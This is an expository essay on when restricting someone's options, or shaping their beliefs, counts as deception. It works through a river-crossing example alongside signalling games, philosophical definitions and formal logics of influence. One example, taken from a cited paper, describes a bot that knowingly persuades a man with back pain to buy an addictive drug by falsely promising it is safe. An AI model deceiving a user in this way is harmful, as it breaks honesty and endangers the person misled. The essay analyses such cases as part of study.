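# When restricting another agent's options or changing its beliefs counts as deception

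## Two ways to steer another agent

Deception, roughly, is getting someone to believe something false. Philosophers since Augustine have tried to define it more exactly, and in recent decades economists, biologists and computer scientists have added definitions, some of them meant to cover insects or machines that may have no intentions. Most of these definitions agree about ordinary lies that the hearer believes. They differ on cases where one agent gets another to do something by taking away a choice, by telling only truths, or by correcting one false belief while leaving another.

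In a hypothetical example, the crossing case, B has to cross a river by bridge, tunnel or ferry. A earns money only if B takes the ferry. B likes the bridge best, then the ferry, then the tunnel, so B will take the bridge if left alone. The case has five variants, and in the last two B starts from a slightly different position.

- *Open closure.* A closes the bridge while B looks on. B takes the ferry.
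- *Secret closure.* A closes the bridge at night. B finds it shut and puts this down to an accident, A lets B think so, and B takes the ferry.
- *False sign.* The bridge stays open, but A puts up a sign at the approach with the word "closed" on it. B reads the sign and takes the ferry.
- *True warning.* B is on the way to the tunnel, with the ferry as second choice. Water has flooded the tunnel. A tells B so, and B takes the ferry.
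- *Partial correction.* B has two mistaken beliefs about the ferry: that it costs twenty euros, when it costs five, and that it takes ten minutes, when it takes an hour. A corrects the price, which was putting B off, and keeps quiet about the time. B takes the ferry.

### What B can do and what B believes

The two closures change B's option set, which is the set of actions B can in fact take at a given moment, whether or not B knows about them. Before A steps in, B can take the bridge, the tunnel or the ferry. Afterwards only the tunnel and the ferry remain, and since B prefers the ferry, A can predict that B will take it. Lorini and Sartor's *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (2014) makes the same point with fruit (STIT stands for "seeing to it that"). An apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table, and the second agent likes them in that order. The first agent eats the apple, so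 the second voluntarily eats the banana. On their account, one agent influences another to do something by seeing to it that every rational choice the other has leads to doing it. The first agent can do this by removing options, adding options or changing the payoffs, as A would do by halving the fare.

The crossing case assumes that closing the bridge doesn't change how B ranks the remaining crossings, but in other cases it might. Ghersengorin (2025), in *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit*, models people who, after losing an option, come to want its substitutes more, so removing one option can reverse their choice between two others. If B sees the tunnel as the closest substitute for the bridge, closing the bridge could lead B to take the tunnel and leave A with nothing.

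The other three variants leave the option set alone and change what B believes. In *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021) call influence by adding or removing options "regimentation" and influence by changing beliefs "persuasion". In one of their stories, John has back pain and reads a bot's message promising a drug that will end all pain without causing dependency. The bot knows that the drug is addictive. John buys it and starts taking it. When his wife Ann learns of the danger, she removes the pills from the closet, and John stops taking them. The bot used deceptive persuasion, and Ann used regimentation.

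The false sign is hard to classify as either route. Bonnet and colleagues assume that agents have perfect knowledge of which actions they can choose, but B, having read the sign, wrongly thinks that crossing the bridge is not an option. The assumption holds if the option is instead described as "walk up to the bridge and try to cross", which B knows is possible. B is then mistaken about the result of trying. On either description, A has changed only a belief, but B behaves just as if the bridge were gone.

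A could also influence B without regimentation or persuasion, for example by charming B or making B feel guilty about the ferryman's empty boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of such tactics, which fall short of coercion but don't involve giving reasons. None of the five variants relies on these tactics.

### Belief by degrees

So far B has either believed something or not. Hájek and Lin (2017) distinguish traditional epistemology, which centres on knowledge and belief, from Bayesian epistemology, which deals mostly in credences. A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a possibility, from 0 for "certainly not" to 1 for "certainly". The distinction matters for deception because a definition based on false beliefs and one based on credences can classify the same event differently. Fallis and Lewis observe in *Toward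 a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a big bet at the poker table may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

Credences attach to states, which are ways the world might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes these possibilities as mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, meaning that exactly one is actual. If B wonders whether the bridge and the tunnel are usable, there are four states, since each may be usable or not. Suppose B gives each state a credence of 1/4, then learns for certain that the tunnel is flooded. B gives a credence of 0 to the two states in which the tunnel is usable and scales up the other two in proportion until the total is 1, so each has 1/2.

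### Lying, misleading and deceiving

In everyday speech, people use these three words interchangeably. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the traditional definition of lying, which is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. By this definition, a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, and even if it is true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is elsewhere, but the man turns out to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man was.

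Unlike lying, deceiving requires success and does not require a statement. An attempt that changes nothing in the other's mind is not deception. In Kant's example of deceiving without a statement, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary had a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes, as Mary intended, that they have not met, she has deceived him without lying.

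Misleading is the broadest of the three. To mislead someone is to leave their beliefs further from the truth, on purpose or by accident. In Mahon's example of accidental misleading, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects the talk to be about C. S. Lewis.

A lies only in the false sign variant, because in the other four A doesn't state anything that A believes to be false. This doesn't settle whether A deceives B in any of those four.

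### How a signalling game works

Game theorists study these questions with a small model called the signalling game. The philosopher David Lewis introduced one version with an episode from the American Revolution, which *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) sets out as a game. The sexton of a Boston church sees whether the British soldiers are staying at home, setting out by land or setting out by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and must choose whether to go home, warn of an approach by land or warn of an approach by sea. The sexton is the sender, who sends a signal about the state he sees, and Revere is the receiver, who acts on that signal alone. Each gets a payoff of 8 if Revere's action fits the state and 0 otherwise, so the sexton has no reason to mislead him.

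A has a reason to mislead B. If we ignore the tunnel, we can treat A as a sender who knows whether the bridge is open and B as a receiver who sees only whether there is a "closed" sign.

| State | B walks to the bridge | B takes the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Bridge shut | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The rows are states, which neither party chooses, and the columns are B's actions. In each cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, so if the bridge is open and B walks to it, A gets 0 and B gets 3. A's signals do not appear in the table because putting up the sign affects payoffs only through what B then does. Economists call such signals cheap talk.

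Suppose that B starts with a credence of 1/2 in each state. Walking to the bridge then has an expected payoff of 1.5 (half of 3 plus half of 0), the ferry has a sure payoff of 1, and B walks. Now suppose that the sign always goes up when the bridge is shut, and that A also puts it up on one in five of the days when the bridge is open. What should B think on seeing it? The rule, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, builds into the definition of equilibrium, is Bayes's formula. For each state, multiply B's starting credence by the probability of the signal in that state, then divide by the sum of these products over all states:

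- bridge open: 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10
- bridge shut: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- credence that the bridge is open, given the sign: (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/2) = 1/6

Walking to the bridge is now worth 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, less than the 1 from the ferry, so B takes the ferry. If there is no sign, B can be certain the bridge is open, so B walks.

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, such as B's "ferry if there is a sign, bridge if there is none." This is B's best response to A's strategy, meaning that no other strategy would give B a higher expected payoff if A's stays the same. Fallis and Lewis assume throughout that the receiver best-responds, as if he knew the sender's strategy. They don't assume that he has worked it out, since evolution or long experience could lead him to the same response.

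An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can do better by changing only its own. The pair just described is not an equilibrium, because each time A puts up the sign on an open day, A gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by being honest. A would therefore do better to put the sign up every day. But a sign that is up every day carries no information, so B's credence stays at 1/2 and B goes back to walking to the bridge. This new pair is an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. B ignores the sign because it is uninformative, and A gains nothing by using it differently because B ignores it. With these payoffs, B walks to the bridge in every equilibrium, whatever A puts up.

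Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) reaches the same result for a job applicant, Sally, who wants the demanding post whether or not she has the ability for it. Her claim to have the ability therefore gives the employer no information. If the payoffs change so that a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding post, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. The false sign therefore needs special conditions to work on B. B may not yet have learned A's habits, or the highway authority may put up nearly all the "closed" signs, so that A rarely gets the chance.

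It isn't obvious how to define lying in a model like this, because a signal's only meaning is its effect on the receiver's credences. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* illustrates this with a child learning a word. If an adult says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time, it is unclear whether the child has heard one lie in five or learned a word for something that is probably a dog. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, avoids this problem by adding messages with accepted meanings to the model. Everyone understands each such message to pick out a set of states, and sending it is a lie when the sender believes the actual state is outside that set. Sobel defines deception separately, by the message's effect on the receiver's beliefs.

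### Two families of definition

The traditional definition of deception is intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A functional definition is sending a misleading signal and benefiting from it, where the benefit explains why the sender sends it. Fallis and Lewis present the functional definition as a generalisation of the traditional one that replaces outright belief with shifts in credence, and intention with benefit to the sender. They want a more general definition because fireflies and butterflies mislead predators and prey without, as far as anyone knows, intending to change another animal's beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed an influential formal version of the functional definition.

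Neither sentence sorts the five variants without further decisions. A profits and wants B on the ferry in all five, so profit and purpose alone do not distinguish them. Open closure, the variant that most plainly constrains B, involves no false belief. Secret closure gives B a false belief about why the bridge is shut, but B would have taken the ferry even knowing the real reason, unless B could have had the bridge reopened. It is also unclear whether closing a bridge is a signal. Sobel's 2019 definition covers actions as well as statements, and B does draw a conclusion from finding the bridge shut. Even a false belief that A deliberately causes may not be enough for deception, since Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deceptive.

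The true warning and the partial correction raise a different problem, because it is unclear what to compare B's beliefs with. After the partial correction, B has one mistaken belief about the ferry instead of two, so B's beliefs are more accurate than before A spoke. But A could also have mentioned the hour-long crossing. Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, and by that comparison B's beliefs are less accurate than they could have been. B may also be worse off in practice, because the remaining mistake makes the ferry look attractive, and B would not have acted on it while believing the fare was twenty euros.

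## Which changes in belief count as deception

The traditional definition of deception mentions only the case where B comes to believe something false. But B might also keep a false belief that B was about to give up, forget something true, or never learn something true. A might cause any of these changes or merely let them happen, and philosophers disagree about which of them are deception.

### From the dictionary to the traditional definition

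Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false". This definition is too broad, because it would mean that a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. It would also mean that Steffi deceived Paul when her remark about "Lewis and the Christians" left him expecting a talk on the wrong Lewis.

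Adding the word "intentionally" excludes these two cases, but the definition still covers honest mistakes. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, and tells Paul so. She intends him to believe it, but she is only passing on her own mistake. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore also requires the deceiver to believe that the belief she causes is false. Adding both conditions gives the traditional definition. Some philosophers reject the additions and hold that people can deceive by accident.

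Definitions of deception differ on whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false or need only not believe it is true. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe. He convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition counts this as deception, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, also includes deceivers who are merely not convinced of what they get others to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that Michael has only misled Gertrude about the bridge, though he may have deceived her about his own beliefs. Carson's wording seems better. The reply fairly describes what Michael knew, but Gertrude steps onto the bridge because of what she believes about it, and Michael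 set out to give her that belief without caring whether it was true.

Carson and others also count it as deception to cause someone to "persist in believing" something false. Suppose B has heard that the bridge is shut for repairs. It reopened this morning, but A takes down the notice announcing this. On this view, A deceives B even though B gains no new false belief, because B would have given up the old one if A had left the notice alone.

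### Chisholm and Feehan's scheme

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's article "The Intent to Deceive" (1977) lists four changes in belief and counts each as deception whether the deceiver causes it or only allows it, which makes eight kinds. Most of the examples in this table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| What happens to the other person | By acting | By letting it happen |
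|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Telling a lie that the person believes | Letting someone believe a news story that your chief executive resigned over his health, when you know that the company forced him out |
| Keeps a false belief | Taking down a notice that would have corrected it | Not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Distracting someone who forgets things for good when distracted | Not stopping something else from distracting that person |
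| Does not gain a true belief | Hiding the newspaper page that reports a harmless earthquake abroad | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan call the changes to false beliefs "positive deception" and the changes to true beliefs "negative deception". They rank the eight kinds by how bad each is in itself, and consider not mentioning the earthquake the least bad.

The list does not include losing a false belief. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) give a slightly longer list that allows for degrees: a true belief weakens, vanishes or fails to arise, or a false belief strengthens, persists or arises. They consider it uncontroversial that every case of one person deceiving another involves at least one of these. Their list also omits the weakening or loss of a false belief. So in the true warning, where B stops thinking that the tunnel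 is usable and learns that it is flooded, nothing on either list happens to B. In the partial correction, A cannot have deceived B merely by removing the mistake about the fare. If A deceived B at all, it was about the length of the crossing.

The rows of the table overlap. Someone who believes the bridge is shut cannot also believe it is open, so taking down the notice both keeps B's false belief in place and stops B from gaining the true one. The last row is a separate category only when the person has no belief about the matter, and those are the disputed cases.

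### Keeping someone ignorant

Chisholm and Feehan knew that they were using "deception" unusually broadly. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon quotes them acknowledging that Augustine and Aquinas accepted hiding the truth and did not call it deception. Mahon agrees with Augustine and Aquinas. In his view, someone who hides the newspaper page keeps the reader ignorant of the earthquake but does not deceive her, because being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga is mistaken, while someone who has no idea is only ignorant.

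Carson draws a similar line with the term "keeping someone in the dark". For Carson, people keep someone in the dark when they know something that person does not and actively prevent them from learning it. They also do so when they fail to share the information, if the other person wants it and it would be easy to give, or if their role leads others to expect it. In Carson's example, he does not keep his neighbour in the dark by never mentioning that he was once a Cub Scout.

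In Mahon's newspaper example, hiding the page only keeps the reader ignorant. This is because she has no belief about whether there was an earthquake. If she had been wondering about it, found nothing in the rest of the paper and concluded that there hadn't been one, the same act would have deceived her by giving her a false belief.

Erasing someone's memory of a relationship very likely leaves them with a false belief as well as making them ignorant. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company called Lacuna erases its clients' memories of a past relationship and of their visit to the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lacuna as making its clients ignorant without deceiving them, at least if no false belief results. But if you asked a client afterwards whether he had ever met his former partner, he would say no rather than that he couldn't tell,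 because people normally take having no memory of a relationship as a sign that there was none. Forgetting a phone number would be a clearer example of ignorance without false belief, since the person knows that there is a number and that he has forgotten it.

If B is unsure whether the bridge is open, B can go and look, but if B is wrongly convinced that it is shut, B has no reason to. This difference between ignorance and error supports Mahon's distinction, but only for people who are aware of their ignorance. The newspaper reader won't look up the earthquake, because it has never occurred to her that there was one. Being unaware of a fact can therefore affect her behaviour in much the same way as being wrong about it.

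Don Fallis, in *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* (2017), treats deceiving someone as one way of making them ignorant, whereas Chisholm and Feehan treat keeping someone ignorant as one way of deceiving them. His example is James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, who told Congress that the National Security Agency did not collect any type of data on millions of Americans. Anyone who believed him was ignorant of the surveillance because they believed it was not happening. Fallis reserves the word "deception" for cases with a false belief, but he argues that leaving people ignorant may be just as bad, since it is also a way of controlling what they do by controlling what they believe.

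Mahon objects that this ignores the difference between a man who conceals his inoperable tumour from a stranger he is chatting to on a plane and one who conceals it from his own children. Mahon calls the first man reticent, because the information isn't relevant to the conversation, and says the second is keeping a secret. He thinks keeping a secret needs a moral justification, as lying does, although a weaker one will do, but he still denies that it is deception. The moral question therefore doesn't settle the question of definition, since Fallis and Mahon both disapprove of some concealment without calling it deception.

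Chisholm and Feehan have a better argument if beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the poker player's opponent rightly believed that he had the better cards, until her big bet made him unsure and he folded. He lost a true belief but need not have gained a false one. If Mahon is right about lost beliefs, the bluff worked without deceiving him, which seems odd. Mahon could answer that the opponent gained some other false belief, such as that she would not bet so much on a weak hand. He might have, but a player can also fold just because he can no longer tell who has the better cards. Mahon's view is easier to defend in the case of the reader who never hears about the earthquake, because nobody has shaken a belief that she already held.

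Usage outside philosophy gives some support to the wide definition but doesn't settle the matter. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a book on human performance, divides deception into dissimulation (hiding or withholding information) and simulation (putting out wrong or misleading information).

### The evidence condition

None of these definitions specifies how the deceiver produces the false belief. Suppose Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. He could operate on Ben's brain, give him an electric shock or drug him. He could get Ben to read an existing book that claims to prove that there are. Or he could write such a book himself and wait for Ben to read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that Andrew deceives Ben only if he writes the book. This view leads to the evidence condition, which requires that the deceiver bring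 about evidence and that the other person hold the false belief on the basis of that evidence.

An agent deceives someone only if the evidence it presents helps cause the person's belief. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016), a review of definitions meant for artificial agents, gives the example of an estate agent who dresses like an experienced professional to impress a customer. The customer thinks the estate agent is an expert, but only because a friend said so. The estate agent has not deceived the customer, because the clothes made no difference to the customer's belief.

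The evidence condition seems right about the operation, since Ben didn't draw a conclusion from anything. It is less convincing about the existing book. If Andrew hands it to Ben as a serious work of scholarship, his recommendation is itself misleading evidence, and Andrew did bring that about. Even if he says nothing and leaves the book on Ben's bedside table, it's hard to see why it should matter so much who wrote it. A more plausible condition would require only that Andrew puts the misleading evidence in front of Ben.

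On either version, influence that bypasses a person's judgement is not deception, even if the resulting belief is false. That doesn't excuse it, since operating on someone's brain to make him believe in vampires is surely worse than writing a silly book. The condition also makes the erased memory harder to classify. The client may falsely believe that he never met the woman. Lacuna altered his brain, but it also gave him evidence for this belief if a gap in one's memory counts as evidence.

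Some influence changes people's judgements without giving them any evidence. In an example from Cohen, a pharmaceutical company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another, a house seller makes the house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Cohen regards both as manipulation but not deception. He says a deceiver gives wrong information to people whose judgement is working normally, whereas the pill company and the house seller make people judge badly even though their information is fine. The pill company hasn't told customers anything false, even by implication, because a pill's being blue doesn't mean "this is stronger" in the way that a packed suitcase means "I am going away".

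Cohen concludes that giving someone misleading evidence is not enough to deceive them. The deceiver must communicate a falsehood, in words or otherwise, and that falsehood must be the reason the victim would give for the false belief. *Deceiving versus manipulating* rejects this definition because it excludes clear cases of deception, and defends a definition based on evidence instead.

In one of Cohen's examples, A tells B something false and so implausible that B doesn't accept it on A's word. B then reasons that A would be taking an absurd risk by saying it if it weren't true, and so comes to believe it, as A had planned from the start. According to Cohen, A has manipulated B but not deceived B, because B's mistake was about how bold A is. Under an evidence-based definition, A has deceived B, because A's willingness to say it was the evidence that convinced B, and A produced it for that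 purpose. It would be strange to say that A didn't deceive B just because the trick had an extra step.

Both accounts classify the blue pills the same way, as long as the customers are responding to an association and don't regard the colour as a sign of strength. The accounts differ on how much the classification matters morally. Cohen thinks deceiving is normally worse than manipulating. *Deceiving versus manipulating* replies that non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than he supposes, especially online, so his view implies that much of what happens on the internet is morally better than old-fashioned deception.

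Manipulation need not involve false beliefs. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who uses guilt to influence her adult daughter's private decisions. The guilt works even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing.

### When silence deceives

On the traditional definition, a lie needs a statement, so merely keeping quiet can't be one, even though people talk about "lies of omission". The exception is silence that others can interpret as a communication, which can be lying (*Lying and Omissions*, 2018). In a Californian case, *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. *Lying by Omission* mentions another example, the "warrant canary". A company regularly publishes a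 notice that it has received no secret order to hand over data, so that users can infer it has received one if the notice disappears.

Silence can deceive. Carson's rule, which Cohen also quotes, is that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Mahon points out that this rule is in tension with Carson's account of keeping someone in the dark. Carson meant to distinguish that from deception, but a person who stays silent when their role requires them to speak fits both descriptions.

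Under the evidence condition, failing in a duty to speak deceives someone only if they form a false belief by treating the silence as evidence. Suppose that A, the port officer who has to announce ferry delays, says nothing about a two-hour delay today in order to sell more tickets. B, a regular passenger, knows that A always announces delays, hears no announcement and concludes that the ferry is on time. A tourist who has never heard of the announcements also thinks that the ferry is on time, but only because of the printed timetable. A has failed in the same duty to both of them but has deceived only B, because only B relied on the silence.

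There can also be deception without a duty. If a neighbour has always phoned B about delays as a favour, and one morning deliberately doesn't phone so that B will think there is no delay, the neighbour has deceived B. The deception depends on B expecting to hear about delays and drawing a conclusion from not hearing. A duty matters mainly because it creates such expectations. Reticence usually isn't deceptive because it doesn't defeat an expectation of this kind. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Mahon quotes, observes that people know the conventions about what others will keep to themselves. The stranger on the plane doesn't expect to hear about the health of the passenger beside him, so he can't conclude from that passenger's silence that the passenger is well.

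Patients have strong expectations about what their doctors will tell them. Cox and Fritz (2016) write that people often condemn doctors who lie outright but are less critical of those who deceive without lying. They list withholding information about medical errors and not telling patients about resuscitation decisions among the kinds of non-disclosure that critics had recently challenged. A patient who trusts her surgeon to tell her about any mistake will take his silence to mean that there was none. If he did make a mistake and is relying on her to draw that conclusion, he is deceiving her. If she has never considered that he might have made one, he is keeping her ignorant, which may be just as serious a failure.

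Chisholm and Feehan count as deception every change on their list that someone allows to happen, which makes deception extremely common. The man who decides not to tell a stranger about his tumour would be deceiving the stranger, and so would anyone who heard about the earthquake and decided not to mention it because it seemed unimportant. Heidenreich avoids this by treating withholding information separately, as the intentional failure to offer information that would help someone acquire a true belief or correct a false one. His estate agent withholds information by not telling the customer that the last tenant left because of noisy neighbours. On this view, the agent could still also be deceiving a customer who knows that agents have to disclose such things and takes the silence to mean that the neighbours are quiet.

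### The false sign

The false sign satisfies every definition so far, because A intends B to believe something that A knows is false, and B believes it. Even Cohen's narrow definition applies, because the sign communicates a falsehood and B would give the sign as the reason for believing it. B also loses the true belief that the bridge is open, so the case belongs in two rows of Chisholm and Feehan's table.

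Now suppose that B has doubts about the sign, so that seeing it lowers B's credence that the bridge is open only to 0.3. With the earlier payoffs (3 for crossing an open bridge, 1 for the ferry), B takes the ferry whenever that credence is below 1/3. B now thinks the bridge is probably closed, but many people would call this a suspicion, not a belief. If they are right, B has lost a true belief without gaining a false one. Chisholm and Feehan would say that A has deceived B. By the traditional definition, A has only tried to, although B takes the ferry and A gets the money just as before.

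Who put up the sign may also matter. The highway authority might have put it up during repairs and forgotten to remove it. If A then leads B along the path past the sign, A is using evidence that someone else made. Under a strict version of the evidence condition, A does not deceive B, just as Andrew does not deceive Ben by getting him to read another author's book. This seems wrong in both cases for the same reason. If A just happens to be nearby, sees B reading the sign and says nothing, Chisholm and Feehan would still call it deception, because A lets B gain a false belief. Under the evidence condition, it is deception only if A's silence gives B a further reason to believe the sign, as it would if A were the bridge-keeper, whom B would expect to mention that the sign was out of date.

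## Restricting what another agent can do

A can steer B onto the ferry without deception by closing the bridge in front of B. But restrictions and deception often occur together, because A can hide a restriction, disguise it or pretend to have imposed one.

### Influence without false beliefs

Lorini and Sartor define influence in STIT logic, in which each moment has several possible futures and an agent's choice rules some of them out. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every future that the agent's choice leaves open, whatever other agents do.

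In Lorini and Sartor's fruit example, once agent 1 has eaten the apple, agent 2's only rational choice is the banana, because agent 2 prefers it to the pear. Lorini and Sartor call this choice voluntary because agent 2 could eat the pear but doesn't want it. They follow the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that people act freely if they would have acted differently had they chosen to.

In their notation, the definition is:

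[i infl j] φ = [i stit] X [j rdstit] φ

- i is the influencer, j is the other agent, and φ is the result, here that agent 2 eats the banana.
- [i stit] means "i sees to it that".
- X means "at the next moment".
- [j rdstit] means "if j's choice is rational, j deliberatively sees to it that". The word "deliberatively" adds that φ was not inevitable.

The definition needs the condition "if j's choice is rational" to avoid a contradiction. Suppose agent 1 saw to it unconditionally that agent 2 would deliberatively eat the banana. Agent 2 would then eat the banana in every remaining future, so eating it would be inevitable and therefore not deliberative. With the condition, agent 2 can still eat the pear but won't if its choice is rational.

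The other agent must therefore keep at least one alternative. If A closed both the bridge and the tunnel and B had to cross, A would have forced B onto the ferry without influencing B in this sense.

The definition also covers cases that hardly seem like influence. Suppose a storm has already destroyed the bridge. B will take the ferry rather than the tunnel whatever A does, so A counts as influencing B to take the ferry even if A does nothing. Lorini and Sartor therefore define "strong influence", which also requires that i could have acted so that j's rational choice would not have led to φ. Agent 1's influence is strong, because if agent 1 had eaten the pear, agent 2 would have taken the apple. A's influence in the open closure is strong for the same reason.

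Neither definition includes the influencer's intentions or the other agent's beliefs. Agent 1 may have eaten the apple out of hunger, in full view of agent 2, who may know everything relevant about the fruit.

### The bot and Ann

Bonnet and colleagues add knowledge and belief to this kind of logic. They can then describe both the bot that persuaded John to take addictive pills and his wife Ann, who removed them. They use three definitions:

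- Influences(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i dstit] X [j rstit] φ
- Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i dstit] X Bⱼ φ
- Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) and Bᵢ X not-φ

Kᵢ means "i knows, given i's own choice, that", and Bⱼ means "j believes that". [i dstit] means "i deliberatively sees to it that", and [j rstit] means "if j's choice is rational, j sees to it that". So to persuade someone is to knowingly make them believe something or keep believing it. To deceive someone is to persuade them of something you believe is false.

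Bonnet and colleagues call the bot's deception malevolent because the bot knows that addiction is bad for John. They assume that John is an optimist, who picks the option that he believes has the best possible outcome. He takes the pills because he thinks that doing so is his only good option, so the deception also influences what he does.

Ann's influence doesn't depend on John's optimism. With the pills gone, he can only do nothing, which is rational whether he is an optimist or a pessimist. By Lorini and Sartor's earlier definition, Ann would not have influenced John, because she left him no alternative. That definition seems closer to ordinary usage, since we wouldn't say that locking someone in a room influences him to stay there. But the newer definition is more convenient for comparing restrictions with persuasion, because it covers restrictions that leave a single option.

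Unlike the traditional definition, the formula for deception does not require the belief to be false. Under the formula, if Sartre's prisoner had known that the interrogators would believe him, he would have deceived them about the cemetery, even though his comrade was there. That seems wrong, since their belief about where to look would have been true. The formula also excludes Michael, who convinced Gertrude that a bridge was safe without knowing whether it was. Bonnet and colleagues put people like him in a separate category, persuasion by smooth-talking.

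### When a restriction also deceives

Ann's removal of the pills fits the definition of influence but not that of persuasion or deception. This leaves open what John will think when he wants a pill, which differs across four versions of the story.

| Case | What Ann does | Are the pills gone? | What John wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open restriction | Takes the pills and tells John | Yes | Nothing |
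| Hidden restriction | Takes the pills while John is out, and John doesn't look in the closet | Yes | That he can take a pill tonight |
| Staged restriction | Takes the pills and leaves an empty packet on the table | Yes | That he has used them all |
| False report | Leaves the pills in a drawer and tells John that she has thrown them away | No | That he can't take a pill |

The open restriction involves no deception, and the false report is an ordinary lie. The staged restriction is also deception, because Ann arranges the packet so that John will draw a false conclusion. It probably meets even Cohen's narrow definition, since an empty packet on the table conveys that the pills have run out, much as Kant's packed bag conveys that its owner is going away.

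The hidden restriction is harder to classify. John still believes that there are pills in the closet, but that belief became false when Ann took them. Chisholm and Feehan's table has no obvious row for this, although they would count it as deception if Ann later let him keep the belief. Ordinary usage suggests that the removal itself isn't deception. A pickpocket leaves you believing that you still have your wallet, but people would say that he robbed you rather than deceived you. If he also slips a folded newspaper into your pocket so that you won't notice the missing weight, he has done both. Ann would likewise deceive John if she refilled the packet with mints.

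When A closes the bridge openly, the restriction is open. When A closes it secretly, the restriction is hidden at first, because B still believes for a few hours that the bridge is open. B discovers the closure before having to choose a crossing, and is then mistaken only about its cause. If A worked at night so that B would blame an accident, A has deceived B about the cause, and the closed bridge is the misleading evidence that the evidence condition requires. If A worked at night only to avoid interruption, B's mistake is a side effect, and A deceives B at most by keeping quiet afterwards.

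Either way, the false belief changes what B does only if B could have had the bridge reopened. Suppose the highway authority would reopen it within ten minutes if B phoned to say that A had closed it. B could then phone and wait, but overlooks this option because of the false belief about an accident, so the deception also helps to steer B.

A could also use a real closure to mislead B about another crossing. Suppose B prefers the tunnel to the ferry, so closing the bridge alone would send B to the tunnel. If A also stacks sandbags at the bridge, B may conclude that the river has flooded the tunnel. B then takes the ferry because the bridge is closed and B wrongly believes the tunnel is too.

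The false sign is a false report, which changes B's beliefs but not B's option set. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, builds this distinction into a model of conflicts that records the physical situation separately from each party's beliefs about the available moves. Closing a bridge is a "physical move", while putting up a false sign is a "state-preserving action", which changes beliefs but not the physical situation. Kato points out that older versions of the model record only the physical situation, so they can't distinguish such an action from doing nothing.

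Kato's model records whether an agent has evidence that an option is available, evidence that it is unavailable, both or neither, rather than assigning probabilities. If B crossed the bridge yesterday and sees the sign today, B has evidence on both sides, and what B does depends on B's rule for handling conflicting evidence. Under two of the four rules Kato considers, an option counts as available when the evidence conflicts, so B would go to the bridge. Under the other two, it counts as unavailable, so B would go to the ferry. A sign that is equally visible to everyone therefore deters only some people from using the bridge.

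Kato assumes for simplicity that physical moves don't change anyone's beliefs. In the crossing case, closing the bridge does change B's beliefs, since B sees it close or later finds it shut. A closure that B knows about therefore changes both B's options and beliefs, and it deceives B only if the change in belief is misleading.

### Whether people notice

Hidden restrictions would rarely work if people usually noticed them. To study whether people notice them, psychologists have used magicians' "forcing" techniques, which lead a spectator to a card the magician picked in advance.

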